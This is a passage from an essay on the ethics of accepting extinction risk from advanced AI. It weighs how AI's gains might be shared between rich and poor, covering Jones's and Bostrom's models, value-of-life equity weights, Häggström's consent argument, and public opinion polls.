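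In some rich countries two in three people use AI, compared with about one in 20 in many low-income countries. Nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence* from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), but so do most of the world's people. UNDP warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could widen inequality between countries after a long period of narrowing.

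These figures measure use, which is a poor guide to income from AI. In the United States, 31.3% of working-age people use AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, but American companies sell many of the leading models. A student in Nairobi may learn a lot from a free chatbot without earning any more, and if she pays for a subscription, the money goes abroad. The gap in income from AI could easily be wider than the gap in use.

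Within a country, who gains depends largely on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income, and AI doubles that income but cuts their share to 30%. Workers as a group then earn the same as before, while the income of the owners of machines and companies rises to three and a half times its earlier level. Forecasts of 10–30% growth generally assume that AI can do most human work, so the fastest growth may also be the most unequal unless governments tax and redistribute the gains.

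Medical advances have reached poor countries at very different speeds. Penicillin and DDT spread across the world within a few years in the 1940s. Combination drugs made HIV a treatable illness in rich countries from 1996, but in 2003 they reached only a small minority of the Africans who needed them. A cheap pill against ageing might spread as quickly as penicillin did, but a treatment that required expensive equipment and repeated hospital visits would probably take much longer.

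### The same growth, shared differently

In an invented world, a million rich people each have an income of $50,000 a year and a million poor people each have $2,000. Every year, 10,000 people die in each group. In this world, each doubling of income cuts a group's deaths by 10%. AI then adds 10% to the world's total income, or $5.2 billion a year.

A 1% chance of extinction in this world means 20,000 expected deaths, half of them in each group. The last column of the table shows how long the extra income would take to prevent that many deaths.

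| Who receives the extra income | Rich deaths prevented per year | Poor deaths prevented per year | Years needed to offset a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich only | 149 | 0 | 134 |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 144 | 144 | 70 |
| Everyone, the same amount each | 77 | 1,189 | 16 |
| The poor only | 0 | 1,769 | 11 |

Economic growth is the same in every row, but it prevents about 12 times as many deaths if the poor receive the money. If the rich receive it all, the poor still bear half the risk but get none of the benefit.

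The assumed 10% effect is probably too large for the rich, since the Swedish lottery prizes had no detectable effect on mortality. If money had no effect on the rich group's mortality, growth that went only to them would never offset the risk. For the poor, 10% is more cautious. Pritchett and Summers's long-run estimates for developing countries imply that infant mortality falls by 13–24% for each doubling of income, though income seems to matter less for adults.

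If the rich passed on just a tenth of their gain, the number of deaths prevented would rise from 149 to 480 a year. The argument for faster AI is therefore much stronger if it includes redistributing the gains.

Redistribution doesn't have to wait for AI. If the rich group gave up $5.2 billion of its existing income, its own deaths would rise by about 168 a year and deaths among the poor would fall by 1,769. The net gain is about 90% of what AI would achieve if the poor received all the extra income, without any risk of extinction. The best objection is a political one, that people may share new wealth more willingly than wealth they already have. The case for AI would then depend on a prediction about how generous people will be.

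### Should poor people accept more risk?

Jones finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble on AI than people with high incomes. In his simple model, the highest yearly risk worth accepting is AI's growth rate divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, so the acceptable risk falls.

The next table shows the highest yearly risk that people at different levels of consumption should accept in exchange for 10% growth, according to his formula.

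| Yearly consumption | Utility curvature (*γ*) of 1 | Utility curvature (*γ*) of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 (average American) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| $200,000 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

With *γ* = 2, someone who lives on $20,000 should accept about 14 times as much risk as someone who lives on $200,000. The people who run AI companies are far richer still, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious people in the world, unless they expect an unusually large share of the profits or glory.

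The formula can't show how much risk the world's poorest people should accept. With *γ* = 2, it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption for anyone living on less than about $11,400. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that this may be impossible, because people can't enjoy their consumption unless they are alive. Below about $5,700, the formula implies that people would be better off dead. Much of humanity lives on less than that, and there is no reason to think they would agree.

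The result also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If consumption grew by only 2% a year for the person on $20,000 but by 10% for the average American, the poorer person should accept a yearly risk of no more than 0.8%, about half the American's limit. With *γ* = 2, the poorer person should accept more risk than the American only if their consumption grows by more than about 4.2% a year. So the finding that poor people should take more risk doesn't justify endangering them for growth that benefits only other people.

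### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, sick or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Someone who expects to die soon has few years to lose and may not live to see a later, safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose and more to gain.

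Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Giving the worse off priority makes the best launch date earlier, because they tend to gain from moving quickly. He argues that this holds even for poor countries, whose young populations might seem able to wait, because people there die younger and so still have fewer years left on average.

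Suppose an 80-year-old has eight years left and a 20-year-old has 60, and that a successful launch would give each of them 20 more. The launch increases the 80-year-old's expected years of life if the risk of catastrophe is below 71%, but the 20-year-old's only if it is below 25%. If their years count equally, the cutoff for the two together is 37%. Counting the 80-year-old's years double raises it to 44%, which is the effect Bostrom describes.

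Now suppose the treatments take 15 years to reach patients. The 80-year-old will probably be dead by then, so the launch puts their remaining eight years at risk without benefiting them. If the 20-year-old still gains 20 years, the joint cutoff falls to 23%, and counting the 80-year-old's years double lowers it to 21%. Giving priority to the worse off therefore favours an earlier launch only if the benefits reach them quickly. The old and the sick are least able to wait for clinical trials, and the poor often wait longest for new drugs. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but leaves the question of who benefits outside the scope of his paper.

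Giving priority to the worse off can also favor a longer delay, depending on what makes someone badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but years beyond that add little to an already full life. An 80-year-old would then have almost nothing to gain or lose from AI that only lengthened life. A 20-year-old who would reach 70 anyway would risk 50 valuable years and gain none. People who would otherwise die young, or whose remaining years became much better, could still benefit, but Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer.

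He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If medicine restored an 80-year-old's health and kept their friends alive, more years could be as valuable to them as to anyone. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom wanted to go on living even in poor health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

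This is a convincing reply to the claim that life after 70 is worth little, but it doesn't refute a more modest view. Many people would save a 20-year-old before an 80-year-old, even if both would live equally long afterwards, because the 80-year-old has already had so many more years. Bostrom objects with a case in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30, and a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. But both would die at the same age without the drug, so the case doesn't show that having already lived a full life makes no difference.

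### Adding up dollars across countries

Economists often compare gains and losses by converting both into money, which gives the rich most of the weight in comparisons across countries. The value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income, mainly because richer people can pay more for safety. Using the estimate Broughel and Viscusi cite, the VSL would be about $5.2 million for the rich group in the invented world and $152,000 for the poor group. A global sum would then count one rich person's death as equal to the deaths of 34 poor people. The rich would account for 97% of the total loss from a 1% risk of extinction, although half of the people at risk are poor.

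The sum also counts a dollar the same no matter who receives it. Equity weights correct this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. The simplest weight is a reference income divided by the person's own income. If the reference is $50,000, a dollar for someone with an income of $2,000 counts 25 times, and the weight falls as that person's income rises. With this weighting, the poor group's VSL becomes $3.8 million.

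The table shows how many years of extra income would make up for a 1% risk of extinction in the invented world, without discounting. The periods are mostly shorter than in the earlier table because they reflect everything people value about money, rather than only deaths prevented.

| Who receives the extra income | Unweighted dollars | With equity weights |
|---|---|---|
| The rich only | 10.4 years | 18.3 years |
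| Everyone, in proportion to income | 10.4 years | 9.5 years |
| Everyone, the same amount each | 10.4 years | 2.0 years |
| The poor only | 10.4 years | 1.4 years |

Equity weights give more weight to both the gains and the deaths of poor people, so whether they favour speed or caution depends on how much the growth benefits poor people.

Economists disagree about how strong the weights should be. Squaring them would make a dollar count 625 times as much for the poor group and would value a poor person's life at 18 times a rich person's, which few people would defend. Another option is to use the same VSL for everyone, which treats all deaths equally and works well if rich countries pay for the safety measures. If a poor country had to pay, it could spend money on small reductions in risk when its people would rather spend that money on food.

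### Consent

The calculations so far cover whether people would benefit from the gamble but leave out whether they agree to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump over a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and their family. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Häggström complains that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous AI would put at risk for their consent.

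Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this rule can't apply to AI. If every person on Earth had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and most technological progress would end. He instead proposes collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

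A defender of faster AI can answer that delay is also imposed on people without their consent. A woman with incurable cancer might gladly accept the risk, but she has no say if a government bans the AI that might have saved her. Bostrom makes a related point when he compares AI to heart surgery.

This reply shows that delay needs justification, but it doesn't make the two cases equal. The woman can consent to dangerous surgery on herself, but she can't consent for the other patients in the hospital, and launching superintelligence would put all of them at risk too. A ban withholds a possible rescue from her, whereas a failed launch would kill people who were in no danger. Voters can also reverse a ban, though that would be too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

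Neither policy can get everyone's agreement, which leaves some form of majority decision. U.S. elections would still be a weak substitute for what Häggström wants, because Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. A majority of healthy people might also give too little thought to those who are dying.

### How much risk would people accept?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts above 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk would be more likely than not to cause human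 extinction.

Many members of the public appear to be much more cautious than Aaronson. In a survey of 933 Australians described by Noetel (2026) in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If catastrophe means extinction and people have 40 years left on average, the expected gain in years of life is about 50 times the expected loss. In Bostrom's simplest model, a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 33%.

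The answers may show that people care about more than their own lifespan, as Häggström suspects. They may also show that people don't believe the promised benefits would arrive. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. We also can't learn from a short survey question what someone would choose after thinking about it for a week, especially someone with a serious illness.

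Noetel also reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe were extinction, the delay would avoid about 370 million expected deaths. About 620 million people die in ten years, so the delay would save lives overall unless AI could have prevented more than about 60% of those deaths. Even someone who counts only present lives could therefore reasonably support the delay, unless they expect AI to eliminate most causes of death almost immediately.

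American polls also find little support for developing AI as quickly as possible, though most don't ask people to weigh a specific risk against a specific benefit. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, while 9% would put speed first. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it may have chosen questions that favor them.

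The same public doesn't want to give AI up. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they also preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Most of these answers fit developing AI slowly under strict rules and give little support to a race or a permanent ban.

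These polls covered only people in the United States and Australia, who are rich by world standards. If Jones is right, people in poorer countries might accept more risk, but only if they expected to share in the gains.
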